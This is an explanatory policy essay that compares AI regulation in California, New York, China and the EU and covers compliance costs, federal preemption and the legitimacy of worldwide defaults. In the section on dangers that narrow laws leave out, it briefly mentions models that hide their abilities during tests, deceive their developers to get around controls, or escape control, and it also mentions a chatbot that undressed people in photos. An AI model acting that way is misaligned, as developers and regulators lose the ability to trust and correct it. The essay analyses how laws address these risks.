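Different rules on the same subject are often compatible. Chatbot reminders, for example, are due every three hours in New York and under SB 243, and after two hours in China's draft rules. A single interval *t*, in hours, satisfies all three if

$$t \le \min(3, 3, 2) = 2$$

A chatbot that showed everyone an AI notice and a break reminder every two hours would meet the timing rules in all three places. But it would annoy many adults, so a company might prefer separate versions.

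The rules on marking AI-generated images are compatible too, since neither the EU nor California forbids what the other requires.

China's content rules show the limits of this test. Few laws elsewhere require a chatbot to discuss the Tiananmen crackdown, so a company could lawfully offer a single model worldwide that refuses to discuss it. The duties don't conflict, but people outside China would get a worse model and no extra safety.

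Rules on keeping and deleting data can conflict directly, though such conflicts affect stored data and not the model's weights. The 48-hour deletion rule in the July version of SB 1119 could have clashed with a court order to preserve evidence. In 2025, a court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted, because of a copyright case. A statute can avoid this problem by making an exception for legal proceedings.

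### Objections to Adam's Law

The bill's authors answered the industry mostly by amending it. The table compares objections recorded in the committee's July analysis with the final law.

| Objection | Who raised it | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with SB 243 on reminders and sexual content | TechNet | Replaces SB 243's duties towards known minors |
| Audits cost too much | TechNet, the Chamber of Commerce's coalition and the American Innovators Network | Start by 2029; operators with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032 |
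| Punitive damages are excessive | The Chamber's coalition | Dropped |
| "Excessively sycophantic" is too vague | The Chamber's coalition and the American Innovators Network | Covers flattery out of proportion to the context |
| Fixed time limits don't suit general assistants | TechNet | Kept, as defaults that a parent can change |

The new wording on flattery only partly meets the objection. Under the July version, flattery was excessive if it was likely to undermine a user's autonomy, which is hard to show from a single reply. The final version is easier to apply to a reply, but people can still disagree about what is proportionate. The Chamber's coalition had asked for a ban on specific, identifiable conduct instead.

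On time limits, TechNet gave the example of a 17-year-old who uses a general assistant for schoolwork. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which supported the bill, argued that strict defaults help parents who "cannot realistically keep up with every new parental control". Both points are reasonable. Because the default applies without any action from parents, it protects children whose parents never open the settings, but it also interrupts the 17-year-old's schoolwork.

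The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, also argued that the flattery rule could violate the right to free speech. The committee's staff replied that a government can restrict an AI that operates on its own, and that the bill mostly covers things an adult could be prosecuted or sued for saying to a child. The second argument works for sexual messages and encouragement of self-harm, but not for flattery, because an adult can legally flatter a child. The flattery rule therefore looks more vulnerable to a court challenge than the rest of the law. A developer that expects such a challenge has a reason to try complying through a system prompt before retraining a model, because it can quickly delete the prompt if a court strikes down the rule.

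### What compliance costs

The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) gives the best-known official figure, an estimate that its proposed digital reforms could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The reforms also cover data and privacy law, so the figure doesn't show how much AI rules alone cost. It also includes only the savings from changing the rules, not their total cost.

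One calculation in the Commission's supporting document shows how such estimates work. To find the yearly saving for public authorities from a change to one data law, the Commission multiplied the number of member states by the staff time saved in each and the average cost of a full-time employee:

$$27 \times 0.5 \times €62{,}712 \approx €847{,}000$$

The Commission assumed a saving of half a post, and if the saving were a quarter of a post, the total would halve. The Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank, calls the package's savings estimates "overly simplistic and one-sided" and argues that other effects could outweigh the savings. Nobody appears to have published a comparable estimate for American chatbot laws.

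The clearest official admission of unexpected costs concerns a broad law, the EU's AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the Act, describes the compliance burden as "heavier than expected" and attributes this to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. A company with a broad duty, such as managing risk properly, needs to know what counts as enough, but it can follow a one-hour limit without waiting for a standards committee. Each narrow rule may therefore be easier to interpret, even if a company has more of them to track.

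Fixed costs weigh more on small firms. If an audit cost $200,000, it would take 10% of the revenue of a startup earning $2 million a year, but 0.001% of the revenue of a company earning $20 billion. The German AI Association's *Digital Omnibus on AI* complains of "disproportionate regulatory burdens" on smaller European firms. However, a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), cites scholars who believe the AI Act "sets guardrails, not barriers" and could increase trust in AI.

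Exemptions reduce the burden on startups but can leave risky products uncovered. Under Adam's Law, a small companion app with a poor safety record could go without an independent audit until 2032. A company's revenue is a better indicator of whether it can train a frontier model than of whether its chatbot is dangerous for a lonely teenager.

### Dangers that narrow laws leave out

Adam's Law bars a chatbot from telling a child that it is human. None of the narrow laws discussed here covers a model that deceives its own developer, for example by hiding its abilities during a test, though three sets of broader rules do.

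California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and must publish their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, including cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

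New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, applies from January 2027 and imposes similar duties. It requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours, while SB 53 usually allows 15 days.

The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. As Christoph explains, the chapter covers developers of models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. They must test a model before release, send a report on it to the European Commission's AI Office, and report serious incidents by deadlines that depend on severity. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act's underlying duties are binding.

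| Danger | Narrow laws | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | EU code's safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging a child to self-harm | Chatbot laws in California and New York | Not covered | Not a named risk |
| Sexual deepfakes | EU ban and criminal laws | Not covered | Not a named risk |
| Help with a large cyberattack | Criminal laws aimed mainly at the attacker | Covered if catastrophic | Covered |
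| Help with biological weapons | Criminal laws aimed mainly at the user | Covered | Covered |
| Deceiving the developer or escaping its control | None of those discussed here | Covered if a catastrophe could follow | Covered |
| Flattery of adults | Little coverage | Not covered | Only as part of large-scale manipulation |

Broad rules don't make narrow ones unnecessary. xAI agreed to sign the code's safety chapter in the summer of 2025, but a few months later its chatbot was editing photographs to undress people. The chapter concentrates on other kinds of danger.

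The table's last row shows a gap in both kinds of law. A chatbot that praises a pensioner's bad business plan breaks no rule in the table and causes no catastrophe. Many such small harms could add up to a large one, but they are unlikely to meet a threshold of 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage from a single incident.

### Whether the broad rules changed more

The broad rules apply in more places than most narrow ones because they cover the model itself. A developer tests whether a model will help with weapons before releasing it. Running a separate test for Europe would save nothing, so users in Fresno and Lisbon get the same tested model.

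But developers were doing much of what the rules require before the rules existed. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first policies on catastrophic risk in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. SB 53 then made such policies compulsory for large developers in California and made it riskier to ignore them. Adam's Law had a similar effect on OpenAI's protections for teenagers. After its models caused the incident at Hugging Face, OpenAI, which is bound by SB 53, asked California to strengthen the law.

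So far, narrow laws have probably changed more of what users get, such as Claude's worldwide watermark, while broad laws have had more effect on what developers document, test and report. A developer that finds a danger in a required test may retrain the model, but it can also add a classifier, as Anthropic did for hacking requests to Fable 5. There is little evidence that either kind of law has by itself made a shared model's weights safer.

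Reporting duties could still have a larger effect if regulators agree on a format. A developer can meet every deadline by working to the shortest one that applies, but the contents of the reports are harder to combine. Christoph warns that without a common structure, a company may have to prepare "five different packages" about the same model. A common format would make one worldwide safety report the cheapest option, but it would not make anyone's standard for acceptable risk stricter.

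### The American fight over preemption

A federal law can preempt, or override, state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That November, Republicans tried again to block states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and asked for a proposal for a national law. The proposal was supposed to exempt states' child-safety rules, which put laws such as Adam's Law less at risk than SB 53. California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs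 of Trump executive order* (2025).

According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025 and argues that neither the president nor federal agencies can erase state AI laws. EPIC is right that an executive order can't repeal a state law, but an agency can sometimes override one if Congress has given it the power to regulate the subject.

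The most ambitious bill came in June 2026, when Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have faced audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

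GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the draft as preempting state laws "related to AI development". SB 53 and the RAISE Act seem to fit that description better than a limit on how long a child can chat. The draft might therefore have suspended the states' rules on deception and loss of control while leaving many of their product rules in force. Adam's Law would have been difficult to classify, because its requirement to assess a chatbot before release also affects development.

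Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), Klaassen, Klonick and Smith expect the patchwork to continue but think the election could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight. A simple ban on state laws now looks unlikely. A strict federal standard would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

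### The EU's 2026 amendments

The Council of the EU announced that, under the amended AI Act, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems start in December 2027 and the rules for high-risk AI inside products start in August 2028. Critics disagree about how much has changed. EDRi, a digital rights group, called the Commission's original proposals a "sweeping deregulation agenda", according to CIO Dive. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and calls the adopted changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo's description seems closer for the high-risk rules, since most of the delayed duties are still in the law.

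The delay weakens one way EU rules could affect models elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung expected businesses with high-risk products to demand help from the developers of the models they used. Those businesses now have less reason to demand it before late 2027.

The ban on sexual deepfakes could lead some developers to change the models themselves. The amending regulation's possible safeguards include prompts and filters, but also data cleaning and refusal training, which change the model. Lawmakers added that the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to make images, so a company that controls its own service can probably comply by using filters. A developer that publishes an image model's weights can't rely on filters in its own app. Its safeguards are supposed to withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification".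 A filter that users can easily delete would probably fail that test, which gives the developer a reason to train refusals into the weights or clean the training data. People who download the model in Brazil would then get the same safeguards. It is too early to know whether developers will do this, since the ban has only just taken effect.

The amendments also give the AI Office sole supervision of most systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. OpenAI will have fewer national regulators to satisfy, so it can more easily offer one version across Europe. That doesn't by itself give it a reason to use the same version in Ohio.

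The table gives each change's likely effect on the incentive to adopt one worldwide default. These effects are inferences from Siegmann and Anderljung's comparison of costs, since companies have had little time to respond.

| Change | Incentive for a worldwide default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Weaker | A company unsure whether a state law will survive prefers a local change it can reverse |
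| Freeze on state development laws | Weaker for changes to the model | Many of the state rules left would concern the product |
| Strict federal standard | Stronger | The whole American market would fall under one rule |
| Weak federal standard that displaces state laws | Weaker | The strictest state would no longer matter |
| EU delay for high-risk systems | Weaker until late 2027 | Fewer customers need help from model developers |
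| EU deepfake ban | Stronger for open-weight image models | Everyone downloads the same weights |

### Rules for people who did not vote for them

A worldwide default can impose one place's choices on people who had no say in them. If a developer trains its shared model to satisfy California's rule on flattery, Californian legislators help decide how a chatbot talks to a pensioner in Lisbon, who can't vote them out. Mandarin speakers in Vancouver already have a similar problem with models trained under Chinese political rules.

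But without the law, the company would decide how the model behaves toward him, and he doesn't elect its executives either. California at least published its bill, heard objections and changed the text. The complaint about legitimacy is therefore weaker when a law replaces a company's private decision than when it overrides a choice Portugal has made for itself.

Whether a rule should apply worldwide also depends on the kind of harm. A worldwide block on sexual deepfakes protects the person in the photograph, who may live in a different country from the user. A worldwide rule about how a chatbot should talk to an adult who likes being flattered is harder to justify. For disputed norms like this, a setting in the service layer has an advantage over training the norm into the shared weights, because users or other governments can change the setting much more easily.

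Child-safety measures can also reduce people's privacy when companies apply them beyond the places that require them. Suppose a company used age prediction for 500 million adults worldwide and wrongly flagged 1% of them as minors. Five million adults would have to send a selfie or an identity document to get the normal version back, including many in countries with no such law. A leak of those images could harm them long after they stopped using the chatbot. An alert to parents that brings help to a teenager in Fresno could endanger another teenager whose parents would punish what it revealed.

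California's system for apps collects less personal information. A parent who sets up a child's phone enters the child's age, and the phone tells the app only whether the user is under 13, between 13 and 16, between 16 and 18, or an adult, so the app doesn't need a face scan or a passport. But the system depends on parents setting up the phone correctly, and a company could use the age signal as a worldwide default only if phone makers also offered it outside California.
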